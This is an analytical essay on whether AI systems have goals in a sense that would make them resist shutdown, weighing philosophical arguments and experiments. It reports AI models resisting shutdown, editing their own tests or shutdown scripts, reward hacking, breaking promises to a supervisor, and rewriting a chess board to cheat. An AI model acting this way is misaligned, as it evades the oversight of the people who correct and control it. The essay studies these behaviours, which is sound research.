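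Using a single thin sense of "goal" for people and machines avoids the fourth term, but it may make the first premise false. McCarthy's thermostat has the goal of keeping the room at the right temperature, and anyone can switch it off. An ordinary thermostat isn't a counterexample, because it foresees nothing, but suppose we added a camera and a program that predicts when the owner is about to reach for the switch. The thermostat would then have a goal in McCarthy's sense and foresee being stopped, yet it would do nothing about it, because the prediction doesn't affect what it does. For the first premise to be true, "pursues a goal" has to mean that the system picks its actions by what it expects them to lead to. That is a stronger claim, so the second premise needs better evidence.

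If "goal" is a metaphor, the hearer can reasonably expect the effects on which the likeness is based, as someone who hears that God is angry can expect punishment. Whether those effects include evading shutdown depends on why people used the metaphor. If they called a system determined because they had seen it evade shutdowns, the conclusion that it will do so only repeats what they saw. If they called it determined because it kept working on a hard problem, the metaphor alone gives no reason to expect it to evade shutdown. Other evidence might, such as a likeness that has held up across many kinds of obstacle, but that evidence would support the conclusion without the metaphor.

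### Scotus's demand and Cajetan's reply

Medieval logicians disagreed about whether a term used in the sense of proper proportionality could serve as the middle term of an argument. Scotus, who defined a univocal concept partly by its fitness to be a middle term, held that only a univocal concept could serve as one. Li Vecchi (2010), in *Analogical Deduction via a Calculus of Predicables*, points out that Aristotle required only that the middle term not be equivocal, and allowed analogical ones. Aristotle's example was the squid's pounce (the stiff blade inside its body), the fish's spine and the bones of other animals. No single name covered all of them, but they had properties in common, as if they shared one bony nature, and he thought a proof could use those properties.

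Cajetan replied to Scotus along these lines. He granted that using an analogical term leads to equivocation if the reasoner considers the two things it names as different. But if she considers them as proportionally the same, whatever belongs to one belongs proportionally to the other, and the argument holds.

Li Vecchi tests this on an argument about Tiresias, the blind prophet of Greek legend. If Tiresias is clear-sighted, he has true beliefs; he is clear-sighted; therefore, he has true beliefs. Ordinary logic counts the argument as invalid because "clear-sighted" refers to accurate eyes in the first premise and an accurate understanding in the second. Li Vecchi repairs it by adding that both are kinds of accurate perception and that each relates to its own objects in the same way. He agrees with Cajetan that the inference depends on this shared proportion, but Cajetan had not allowed that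 analogical terms fall under a common kind.

A follower of Scotus could fairly answer that this concedes the point. The phrase "perceives accurately" can serve as the middle term, with one sense throughout, so the argument no longer needs "clear-sighted". Who is right matters little to the argument about machines, because on either view somebody has to say what the two cases have in common, and the conclusion has to follow from that.

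In the case of the woman and the plane, her wish and what she foresees together lead her to the action that she expects to get her there. An AI agent has a goal in the same proportional sense if one of its states, together with what it foresees, leads to the action that it expects to make the tests pass. The woman leaves early because of how her wish and foresight work together, and her having a body or feeling impatient adds nothing to the explanation, so the conclusion carries over to the agent. An argument of the same form fails when it runs that whatever sees is dazzled by strong light, the intellect sees, and so the intellect is dazzled by strong light. Eyes are dazzled because of what they are made of, not the relation that eye and intellect share.

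Cajetan added that one must always preserve the proportion, so the conclusion may change form too. The woman leaves early to avoid being stopped. An agent might instead hurry, save its work where another process can pick it up, or edit the script that would end its run. Being stopped may also mean something different for an agent. If a thousand copies of a model work on one problem, ending one of them hardly threatens the result, and the argument gives no reason to expect that copy to resist.

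Li Vecchi mentions that David Hume thought arguments with analogical middle terms could at most make their conclusions probable. Even if Hume was right, a fair probability that an agent would tamper with its own shutdown script is reason enough for an engineer to deny it access to the script.

### Defining the word by behaviour

Most people who now defend the argument avoid the dispute by stipulating what they mean by "goal". The British mathematician Timothy Gowers approached it as a sceptic. In January 2025 he recorded a three-hour conversation, still unreleased, with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who argues that advanced AI would probably kill everyone. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) recalls that his main objection at the time was that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill us. He now calls his earlier arguments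 "layer-1", meaning that they come to mind first and already have well-known answers. He says that a sceptic needs a reply to those answers, but he does not claim that they are final.

His own answer is a definition. As Cheung reports, Gowers sets aside felt urges and means by wants "outward behaviour that it is reasonable to think of as fulfilling aims", where the aims result from training. Cheung writes his estimate of the risk as a product of three probabilities:

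P(doom) = P(W) × P(K | W) × P(A | K, W)

Here W means that AI has wants, K that it wants to kill us, and A that it can kill us. The vertical bar means "given", so the second factor is the probability that AI wants to kill us if it has wants. Gowers puts the first factor at "basically 100%", because training with a reward makes a model very good at getting the reward.

Some invented numbers show what follows if he is right about that factor.

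| Reader | P(W) | P(K given W) | P(A given K and W) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried | 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| Unsure that AI has wants | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.015 |
| Sure that it has wants, but doubtful that it would want to kill us | 1 | 0.001 | 0.3 | 0.0003 |

Being quite unsure whether AI systems have wants only halves the estimated risk. The third reader agrees with the first on that question but estimates a risk a hundred times smaller. People whose estimates differ that widely must disagree mainly about what AI systems would want and what they could do.

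A stricter definition of "want" doesn't by itself reduce the risk. A reader who takes the word to mean a felt longing might put P(W) at 0.01 and, keeping the worried reader's other numbers, also get 0.0003. But the formula leaves out any chance of doom without wants. That is reasonable on Gowers's definition, because a system that doesn't even behave as if it had aims is very unlikely to kill us in the way he has in mind. (People might still use it to kill, but that is a different risk.) On her definition, the formula also leaves out every unfeeling system that behaves exactly like a feeling one. If those systems are just as dangerous, they add 0.99 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.0297, which brings the total back to 0.03.

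"Wants" occurs in the definitions of both W and K, and must keep the same sense there too. Someone may accept that AI has wants in the behavioural sense, but then imagine hatred when asked whether it would want to kill us, and so give a tiny probability. The usual argument involves no hatred. *The Problem*, which Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and four others wrote in 2025 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California, gives the example of an AI whose goal is to move a ball up a hill. People who get in its way are obstacles in the same sense that a wall is.

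The same document says that a system shows goal-oriented behaviour if it "persistently modifies the world in ways that yield a specific long-term outcome", whether or not it has human-like desires, preferences or emotions. Its example is Stockfish, a leading chess program, which tries just as hard to win whatever its opponent does, but changes its plans at once when a move interferes with them. MIRI argues that being shut down or having its goal altered would also interfere with a capable system's plans, so the system would need no instinct of self-preservation to avoid either.

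Stockfish supports only half of that argument. It plays relentlessly to win, but anyone can close the program mid-game, because its calculations cover only positions on a board. Evidence for the other half has to come from systems that take account of the computers they run on and the people who operate them.

The two behavioural definitions also differ. An agent that works hard to pass a set of tests this afternoon has a want on Gowers's definition, but that is not enough for MIRI's, which requires persistence and a long-term outcome. A writer who shows that current systems have wants in Gowers's sense and then argues from wants in MIRI's sense is again equivocating, even though neither definition involves feelings.

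### From "only a metaphor" to "no danger"

Many people infer whether AI is dangerous directly from whether the word "goal" applies to it. Quiceno Osorio comes close to doing this. He opens his paper by saying that the risk is probably not that AI will spiral out of control and turn against mankind, as in fiction. He fears instead that people who rely on it will lose their memory, their critical thinking and their habit of meeting face to face. He also says that machines will not exceed their architecture, and he lists "ends" among the things AI lacks. He doesn't say that this lack of ends will keep machines under control, but it is easy to read him that way.

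The inference keeps the first premise of the syllogism and denies the second. Whatever pursues a goal and foresees that a stop would defeat it tends to avoid being stopped; this system pursues no goal; so it does not tend to avoid being stopped. This is invalid in the same way as arguing that a cat has no heart because dogs have hearts and a cat is not a dog. Many things without goals are hard to stop. A forest fire can jump a gap that firefighters have cleared, and a tumour can stop responding to a drug. Even the philosopher Maarten Boudry, who answers the title question of *What Does AI Want?* (2026) with "nothing much", remarks that a virus may not want to kill you but can still do plenty of damage.

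To conclude that AI poses no danger, the critic would also need the premise that only things with goals in the proper sense can get out of our control. Fires and viruses show that this is false. The critic may reply that a fire doesn't outwit anybody, while the fear about AI is that it would. That is true, but then the important question is whether the system can find ways round people's attempts to stop it, and calling its goals metaphorical doesn't answer that.

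If "wants" is a metaphor drawn from behaviour, it does rule out some inferences. Someone who hears that a system wants to avoid being shut down may imagine that it fears death or resents whoever could shut it down, but the metaphor supports neither conclusion. This affects what they should predict. A system that valued survival for its own sake would resist being shut down even after finishing its task. A system that avoided shutdown only because it would prevent the task from being completed would let people shut it down afterwards, and might shut itself down if that were the quickest way to finish.

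Comforting inferences fail for the same reason. Pity may stop a burglar who finds an old man asleep in the house, and shame may lead a soldier to refuse an order. Someone who calls an AI's goals metaphorical cannot count on pity or shame to stop it, or assume from its apology for deleting a folder that remorse will make it more careful.

One way to check an argument is to replace its human verbs and see whether it still works. Hinton's sentence could become "a system that works out intermediate steps towards its assigned task may arrive at steps that involve removing people." This version sounds less alarming but, if true, still describes a danger. "The AI will resent us for limiting it" can't be reworded this way, because resentment is all it predicts.

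### Likeness of past effects

It still matters which sense "goal" has. Suppose two men have driven the same route to work every day for a year, one knowing the layout of the city and the other having only memorised the turns. They drive identically until a bridge closes, when the first man takes another bridge and the second is stuck.

Aquinas thought that heaviness belonged to a stone's nature, so he could predict where a stone would go even from a place where nobody had ever put it. Calling God angry gave him no comparable basis for a prediction, because the word describes a punishment without giving its cause. Similarly, suppose a model has sought high scores in a thousand tests. If one lasting state that functions as a desire produced all those results, we have reason to expect the model to seek high scores in the next situation too, however strange it is. But the model may have no habit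 that fits that situation if the results came from a thousand separate habits.

This difficulty especially affects the argument about shutdown, which concerns a capable system with a real opportunity to prevent a stop. People seldom get to observe that situation in advance. A behavioural definition doesn't solve the problem, because "tends to take whichever available route leads to G" covers routes that nobody has yet tried, and so goes beyond any record of what the system has done. Supporting that claim requires either trials varied enough to rule out the possibility that the system only has a collection of habits, or some knowledge of what produces the behaviour.

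The argument for danger requires much less than a nature in Aquinas's sense. It requires only a state that lasts and controls what the system does when circumstances change. That state can be recent, since the man who knows the city may have learned it only last year and an engineer may have trained the model last week. A system without such a state could still be dangerous. A model made up of separate habits might have learned to resist shutdown from stories about robots, and it would resist whenever a situation looked enough like one of the stories.

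### Grace on several kinds of goal-directedness

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) doubts that "goal-directedness" means the same thing at both stages of the argument for danger. On Grace's account, people usually give three reasons to expect superhuman AI to be goal-directed: such systems are commercially useful, training may produce them by accident, and a system with some inconsistent preferences has reason to make itself more consistent. The argument then needs goal-directedness to imply a zealous drive to control everything. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) also starts with the question of what exactly a goal is.

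One exact sense of "goal" is utility maximisation. A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome. A maximiser takes the action with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's number multiplied by its probability given that action. With most utility functions, such a system has a reason to control anything that gives it leverage. Grace imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. Red cubes would satisfy both, but if there is not enough energy for both projects, the two people are rivals.

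No physical system can do all that calculation, so Grace uses "pseudo-agent" for anything that pushes towards an outcome without being a true maximiser. People and thermostats are both pseudo-agents. Many cases lie between a thermostat and a maximiser. A slightly better thermostat would also open and close the windows. A system close to a maximiser would renovate the house, pay for research and build a mining empire, all to keep one room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit.

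Weak pseudo-agents, as she calls them, are near the lower end. They make an outcome more likely without looking for new ways to bring it about. She describes a household robot that runs on a huge number of fixed rules, such as moving north if it is in the hallway. Like the man with the memorised turns, it might succeed reliably, but we would have no reason to expect it to find strange new routes to a tidy house, or to tidy reliably in circumstances its designers never considered.

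Grace adds that companies may prefer such systems. If maximisers cause trouble whenever their goals differ slightly from what the customer wanted, customers will pay for systems that stay within a role, just as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the firm in unforeseen ways. She is also unconvinced that inconsistent systems will repair themselves. Suppose a system prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, and prefers oranges to pears and pears to apples. If it notices a problem with oranges and pears and decides to value them equally, its preferences will still be circular.

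Soares disputes the claim that useful systems could stay weak in this way. In *ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, he says that an AI wants something "in the behaviorist sense" if it keeps reorienting towards a target whatever obstacle it meets, and he makes no claim about its inner states. He argues that long tasks in a large and surprising world keep going wrong in new ways, so any system that completes them must be good at overcoming obstacles in general and must keep returning to its target. MIRI makes the same point about ChatGPT. Observers said both that it didn't seem very goal-oriented and that it was bad at long projects, and MIRI thinks both remarks describe the same fact.

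Events since 2022 favour Soares on this point. Grace guessed that training at the time was producing something more like the robot with fixed rules, though she added that those systems were not the concern. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien note in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (2026) that by 2025 coding agents were completing software tasks that take hours. An agent with only a list of fixed responses would probably fail at such a task, because it would have to deal with errors that no one predicted.

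But Soares's argument does not show that an agent will be a maximiser. An agent may keep returning to its target for six hours and then be finished with it. Grace notes that someone who cares most about winning the timed chess game in front of her shouldn't spend the time raising money for better chess lessons. A goal that ends with the task gives a system little reason to gather power over years, though it does give the system a reason to avoid being stopped before the task is done. Grace's objection therefore seriously weakens the argument for extinction, which needs long-term goals and a strong drive to secure them. It weakens the three-line syllogism less, because that needs only a system that finds ways round an obstacle it can foresee.

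### Boudry on two meanings of "goal"

Boudry almost explicitly accuses the argument of the fallacy of four terms. He says it is perhaps an unfortunate accident of language that we use one word, "goal", for two very different things. In his account, the goals of evolved creatures are bundles of drives that hold in every context, and they come with a sense of self and a deep impulse to stay alive. The goals of digital systems are narrow targets that depend on the context, and they involve no self or wish to survive. He says people who fear AI domination start from the second kind of goal but draw conclusions that follow only from the first.

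Boudry treats deception in the same way. In biology, a deceiver gains something at the expense of the deceived. The deceiver doesn't need a conscious intention, and a moth whose wings mimic something else doesn't know it is deceiving anyone. But deception does require what Boudry calls a locus of interest. The moth's genes fill this role, because deceptive wings lead to more copies of those genes in later generations. The future spread of a deployed language model doesn't depend on whether it fools its user, so Boudry thinks the model shows only the appearance of deception, just as a chatbot that professes undying love shows only the appearance of love.

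This is a strong argument against anyone who thinks that a clever machine must want to live. It doesn't apply in the same way to the syllogism, which does not depend on an impulse to stay alive. The system is supposed to avoid being stopped because it has a target, even a narrow one, and foresees that being stopped would keep it from reaching that target. Boudry's two kinds leave out the most important case, which is a system with no desire to live but with a target given from outside and enough foresight to see what would get in its way.

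Boudry's test for a stake is also doubtful. A mule is sterile, so eating hay does nothing to spread its genes, but it plainly wants the hay. Boudry would presumably say that it inherited its drives from horses and donkeys that did have a stake. The same may be true of a deployed model. If misleading answers raised its scores in training, the algorithm strengthened the parameters that produced them, and the model still has those parameters. Boudry quotes the engineer Eric Drexler, who says that selection in machine learning acts on parameters and training procedures, and that whole systems never face pressure to survive. This is a good reason to doubt that models have acquired an urge to survive, but a weaker reason to doubt that they have acquired a steady tendency to do whatever scored well.

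Boudry also says that a system will sit idle forever if nobody asks it anything. That is true of a chatbot waiting for a question, but it doesn't apply to an agent halfway through a job. One reader replied in the comments that AI had no goals while it was only a chatbot, but that agents now pursue goals for about an hour, and that the length of task they can manage doubles about every seven months. Another pointed to the agents that attacked Hugging Face and argued that a system good enough at optimising needs no malice to act against us. Both readers accept that the goals are narrow and dispute only how long they last and how far a system will go to achieve them.

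The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defends talk of AI drives and motivations. Séb Krier of Google had objected that the group assumed capable AI must be a unitary entity with its own drives. The group answered that people inside the leading laboratories also talk about their models' motivations, because such talk is "useful and predictive". Boudry thinks the group is assuming that drives are the only way to make sense of what AI systems do. He has a point, since a description can predict well without being the only one that does. He also thinks the group misunderstood "unitary". The group replied that it expects many AIs with different goals, whereas Krier was asking whether any single AI has goals coherent enough to count as one agent's. Boudry again cites Drexler, on systems assembled from dozens of specialised models that run briefly and then disappear.

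But a loose assembly can still get round an obstacle. No ant has a plan of the route, but if someone lays a branch across the trail, the colony soon goes round it. If a group of models behaves like that, the second premise can be true of the group, and stopping one model may achieve very little.

Boudry nevertheless says that the appearance of deception can be worrying enough, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents into the wild. If some escape anyway, he expects that people will need docile, fully domesticated AIs to hunt them down.

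## How to test behaviour for goals

Watching a system succeed at familiar tasks doesn't show whether it keeps returning to a target or only has a large stock of fixed responses, as Grace's household robot does. To find out, an investigator has to block the system's usual way of succeeding, as closing the bridge did in the example of the two commuters, and see whether it finds another.

### Pulling two explanations apart

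Suppose a dog follows its owner into the kitchen every evening. It may want company or food, and while the food is in the kitchen, both explanations predict the same behaviour. The owner can find out which is right by going into the kitchen on some evenings while somebody else opens a tin of dog food in the garage, and counting how often the dog goes to each place.

The same test works for the claim that an AI system pursues a goal. The investigator names the outcome precisely enough that two observers would agree on whether it has happened, along with a rival outcome that would explain the same behaviour. She then changes the situation so that no action brings about both, and counts how often the system brings about each over many trials. For the model that altered its tests, the outcome might be a passing result and the rival working code. If she plants a mistake in the test file and locks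 the file so that the model can't change it, only faulty code will pass. A model that aims at a passing result will write the faulty code, while one that aims at working code will write correct code even though it fails the test.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the standard example of a rival that nobody had thought of. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. The rewards in training had all been correct, but they fitted "get the coin" and "get to that spot" equally well.

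*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines a training environment as ambiguous between two goals if the same ways of acting are best for both in every situation the training includes. The paper proves that training in such an environment may produce an agent that keeps its skills in new situations but uses them for the wrong goal. More training of the same kind would not help, because it would reward both goals equally.

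In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) turned school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions with four options and trained language models on them. They deliberately made option A the right answer every time, so a model could earn the full reward either by solving the problems or by always choosing A. They then tested the models on 135 new problems with the answers shuffled. Llama 3.1-8B chose A 94% of the time and got 31% right, against 82% without the biased training. Some larger models in another family still solved the problems, although they had received the same kind of reward. The reward alone therefore did not determine what a model learned to do.

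The same study shows why an investigator has to swap the positions of the options. The researchers gave a small model a choice between a harmful option and honest work. The model chose the harmful option 84% of the time when it was in position A, but never when the same text was in position B. Although the study used only one such prompt, the swap is enough to rule out a preference for doing harm in this case. The model's behaviour was closer to a habit of choosing position A than to the pursuit of a goal.

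### Whether the system would act differently in a different world

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this kind of test to define an agent as a system that would change how it acts if its actions affected the world differently. The paper contrasts this with a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock stops the water as well as anything could, but it would not adjust if someone widened the pipe.

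Their main example is a mouse on an icy strip of three squares. It starts in the middle and can go left or right, but it slips and ends up on the opposite side a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right nine times in ten. If the mouse sets off to the right, it gets the cheese either by not slipping when the cheese is on the right or by slipping when the cheese is on the left:

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

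A mouse that sets off to the left has only a 0.3 chance of getting the cheese. Going right gives it a better chance, so a mouse that wants cheese behaves just like one that always goes right. If the experimenter then puts the cheese on the left nine times in ten, only a mouse that wants cheese will change direction.

Another change to the test distinguishes wanting the cheese from merely heading towards it. Suppose the cheese is usually on the right again, but the ice now sends the mouse the wrong way three times in four. Its best chance of getting the cheese is to set off to the left. A mouse that goes left is choosing its action based on the likely result.

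The definition requires that the mouse can learn about the change, for instance through repeated trials. Otherwise its failure to adapt might only mean that it did not know about the change. For the same reason, if an engineer secretly disconnects a test file from the scoring system and a model keeps editing the file, the engineer learns little about its goals.

Kenton and colleagues apply the definition to a thermostat and conclude that it is not an agent on its own, whereas McCarthy credited it with a goal. If someone modifies the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still turn the heater on whenever the room is cold. The designers would have built the thermostat differently if they had known about the modification, so the thermostat and its design process together do count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues reason similarly about systems trained by reinforcement learning.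 The training process would produce different behaviour in a different environment, but the trained system, with its parameters fixed, generally would not.

This is close to the attribution answer, since it locates most of the goal-directedness in whatever made the system. But a language model can adapt while its parameters stay fixed, because it can read about the change. Suppose someone tells a coding agent that a second program now decides whether its work passes, instead of the test file. If the agent leaves the file alone and starts studying the second program, it has met the condition without any retraining. An engineer can find out in an afternoon whether a given agent would do so.

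### How much a goal helps with prediction

The definition distinguishes agents from non-agents but does not allow for degrees. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) introduced a score. The paper starts from Dennett's intentional stance and counts a system as goal-directed to the extent that assuming it has a goal helps to predict its behaviour.

The score is based on imagined pursuers of the goal at every level of competence, each acting as randomly as that level allows. It takes the one that best predicts what the system does and compares its predictions with those made by treating all the options as equally likely.

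With a single choice between two options, the arithmetic is short. Suppose a model takes the option that serves the goal with probability p. The best prediction then also gives that option probability p. Information theory measures the cost of a prediction in bits. If a forecaster gave an event probability q and it happens, the cost is log₂(1/q), so confident forecasts that come true cost little. The average cost of the best prediction is a quantity called binary entropy:

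H(p) = p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p))

Someone who gives each option a probability of one half pays exactly 1 bit every time. The score is what the goal saves her:

score = 1 − H(p)

A model that takes the goal-serving option half the time scores 0. The score rises to about 0.28 bits if the model takes that option 80% of the time, about 0.53 bits at 90%, and 1 bit at 100%. The paper uses natural logarithms, so a mouse that goes to the cheese with probability 0.8 scores about 0.19 nats, which is equivalent to 0.28 bits.

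The score depends on which situations the test includes, as an invented example shows. A chatbot answers questions with two possible answers, and the user always says which one she believes. One observer says the chatbot wants to be accurate, and another says it wants the user's approval. The user is right in the first 100 trials, so the true answer is also the one that pleases her, but she is wrong in the next 100.

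| Trials | Chose the true answer | Score for "wants to be accurate" | Chose the user's answer | Score for "wants approval" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User right (100) | 90 | 0.53 | 90 | 0.53 |
| User wrong (100) | 20 | 0.28 | 80 | 0.28 |
| All 200 | 110 | 0.01 | 170 | 0.39 |

The two observers are tied after the first 100 trials, and a thousand more trials of the same kind would not break the tie. Over all 200 trials, approval predicts the chatbot's answers fairly well, while accuracy hardly predicts them at all.

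The middle row looks wrong, because a chatbot that gives the true answer only 20 times in 100 scores 0.28 for accuracy. The measure gives the same score to a system that reliably defeats a goal as to one that reliably serves it, because knowing about the goal helps predict the behaviour of both. MacDermott and colleagues point this out and suggest making the score negative whenever the system does worse than chance. An investigator can also avoid the problem by including both kinds of trial, as in the bottom row.

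Small samples can also mislead. A fair coin that lands heads seven times in ten scores 0.12 bits for "wants to land heads", and about a third of ten-flip runs with a fair coin are at least that uneven. The unsigned score can't fall below zero, so chance can only raise the coin's score.

An easy goal also gets a lower score. In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area in a small grid from one square to four. Even an agent that acted perfectly then scored lower, because more of the ways it could have moved would also have reached the target. This seems right, since hitting a barn door with a dart is little evidence of having aimed.

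### Whether models use the abilities they have

A weak chess player may try as hard to win as a strong one, but her moves serve the goal less reliably. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, objected that earlier measures confuse trying with being able. Everitt had helped to write both of the earlier papers. The new measure divides what a model achieves by what it could have achieved had it used its abilities fully, after subtracting what random action would achieve from both:

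(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

The researchers tested this by having a model build the tallest possible tower out of two simulated toy blocks. The model could measure the blocks any number of times, but each measurement contained a random error, so doing the task carefully meant averaging several measurements. A separate task, estimating the height of one block, showed how well the model could measure. Suppose random towers average 15 centimetres, and the model would average 17 if it measured as well as it can, but it actually averages 16.5. Its score is its actual improvement over random, 1.5, divided by the possible improvement, 2, which gives 0.75.

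They ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic 30 times on each task, with three, four and five blocks. Most did not use their abilities fully. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was a step in a larger job than when it was the whole job. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure several times, and continued without doing so. The length of the text the models had to keep track of did not explain the drop. One model did somewhat better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter.

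The models ranked in roughly the same order on all the tasks, which suggests that the score measures something fairly stable in them. But a low score could mean either that the model pursues the goal only weakly or that it is also pursuing another goal, such as finishing quickly, which its training may have rewarded. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this, and stress that they tested only goals stated in the prompt. Their models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to current agents.

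*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), a later paper, tested whether agents keep to a goal over a long task. It put them in charge of a hedge fund in a simulated stock market and instructed them to maximise profits. Recent agents kept to that goal well, even when researchers pressured them to abandon it. But when they took over from a weaker agent that had already drifted, and could see its record, they often drifted too and did not correct themselves. How well an agent keeps to its goal when it starts a task from scratch is therefore weak evidence of how well it will do so when it takes over another agent's unfinished work.

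### What the system believes

An agent's actions depend on both its beliefs and its goals. A man who walks away from the station may not want to catch the train, or he may think the station is in the other direction. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that researchers are often unsure of both a model's goals and its beliefs, so many combinations will fit the same behaviour.

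Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tried to get round this problem by examining both behaviour and internal representations. They had a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, navigate simple mazes drawn as text, one step at a time. Rotating a maze, reflecting it or swapping the start and the finish made no significant difference to the model's performance. This counts against the rival explanation that it had merely learned to favour certain directions or layouts.

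The researchers then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key, opened the door and reached the finish. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. In another maze, with two equally short routes, it picked up a useless key that lay on one of them in 67% of runs. The researchers suggest that the model had learned from games in its training text that keys are worth having. So something besides the stated goal influenced its moves, and nobody would have noticed this while the key was useful.

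To find out how the model represented the maze, they trained a second, small network to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity. It classified about 70% of the squares correctly. It put the model's position and the finish roughly in the right place, but the walls were vague. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right in the reconstructed one. Many of the model's errors therefore seem to come from a wrong representation of the maze, as with the man who has mistaken the way to the station.

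That is evidence that the model has a state that guides its actions, as proper proportionality requires, but it isn't conclusive. The researchers also tried to change the model's moves by altering its internal activity, and succeeded only when they altered all its layers at once. The map they decoded may therefore play little part in choosing the moves. The paper also cites *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, which objects that purely behavioural tests work badly when goals are vague or several agents act together. Neither problem arises in the maze, but most real jobs involve at least one of them.

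### Whether a model follows the grader

"The model wants the reward" is harder to test than a claim about cheese, because a good scoring program, or grader, rewards what the developers want. A model that follows the grader will therefore do the same things as one that follows its developers. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by changing what the model believed. The work came from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour.

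Researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prizes honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave each copy a job it could finish only by using a certain editing tool, and required it to promise a supervisor not to use that tool.

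The researchers did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in an experimental training run without safety training. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

The reversal rules out some simple rival explanations. If the late version had only been trying to finish its work, it would have broken the promise about equally often in both conditions. If it had been doing what the leadership wanted, it would have broken the promise more often when the leadership wanted the task finished, but in that condition it nearly always kept the promise.

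The researchers also checked the method on three models they had trained, one to please the grader, one the users and one the leadership. The method identified the right party in most cases, but with the model trained to please users, it pointed slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to that model's training, which had worked less well than the others'. This is plausible, but a method biased towards the grader would produce the same error. Their finding that o3 became more sensitive to the grader during training is less open to this doubt, because a constant bias would not explain an increase. Over the same period, o3's responses to conflicts that did not involve the grader changed comparatively little.

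In these tasks, "the late version wants the reward" does more than summarise past high scores, because what the model did depended on what it believed the grader would reward, and changed when that belief changed. The experiment doesn't show whether the model pursued the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, as Aquinas's patient wants bitter medicine only for health. Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking, but the difference would matter if there were no longer a grader.

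### The comparison with ape language

Many widely reported experiments have much weaker controls. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI "scheming", or secretly and strategically pursuing goals that people did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. The researchers worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI.

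A chimpanzee named Washoe learned 132 signs, and on first seeing a swan she signed "water bird". She may have invented a name for swans, or she may have signed "water" and then "bird" because she saw both. Nobody had worked out how often such combinations would turn up by chance. The excitement over such signing ended when the psychologist Herb Terrace went through hours of film of his own chimpanzee, Nim. He found that Nim's longest "sentence", of 16 signs, consisted of repeated demands for an orange, and that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the signs.

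Summerfield and colleagues find similar faults in the research on scheming. It relies on striking anecdotes, often lacks hypotheses and control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and uses mental language that its results do not support. One chess study, for example, counted unexpected moves as attempts to cheat, although they may have been bad moves. Summerfield and colleagues accept the study's main claim about one model, o3, which tried to rewrite the board position in 74% of games.

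Critics also ask how much of the alarm comes from the scenario used in the test. Researchers have told a model to answer as many questions as possible and also to shut itself down, and have reported that it sometimes resists shutdown. A model told to recommend one dessert, and also told that another is better, might waver between the two. That result would be formally the same, but it wouldn't alarm anyone. The dessert task would therefore make a good control condition. If models waver over desserts as often as they resist shutdown, the shutdown result is evidence about how they handle conflicting instructions. If they resist shutdown far more often, the critics' explanation fails.

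Defenders of the research can reply that an anecdote can prove that a model is capable of something, which matters if the worst case is bad enough. Summerfield and colleagues answer that when a tennis player wrongly calls a serve out, we need to know how often she does it to tell whether she cheats. That is a fair answer to claims about tendencies, but a single case still refutes the claim that something can't happen.

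Another reply is that the danger is too great to wait for perfect evidence. The critics say that the stakes should not affect how people judge evidence. They are right about belief, but high stakes can justify taking precautions before the evidence is conclusive. For example, a homeowner who smells gas can open the windows without claiming to have proved that there is a leak.

The critics concede that AI improves quickly while chimpanzees do not, and that early publication is sometimes justified. They also compare a model to an actor, whose performance as a gangster does not predict how he will behave at home. The comparison works less well for an agent with tools because, unlike an actor playing a burglar, it may copy real files while playing the role.

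Some later studies have addressed part of the criticism. Højmark and colleagues compared opposite conditions and first tried their method on models whose aims they knew. Mario Giulianelli, one of the critics, later led the maze study.

### How a test can mislead

The easiest mistake is to put a goal in the prompt and then attribute it to the model. In *SchemeArena*, Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested five agents in 400 scenarios and varied the conditions separately. Giving the agent a long-term goal beyond its immediate task increased scheming the most. Some scheming remained without that goal, but the researchers had kept only scenarios in which at least one model had already schemed, so their rates don't show how often it happens elsewhere.

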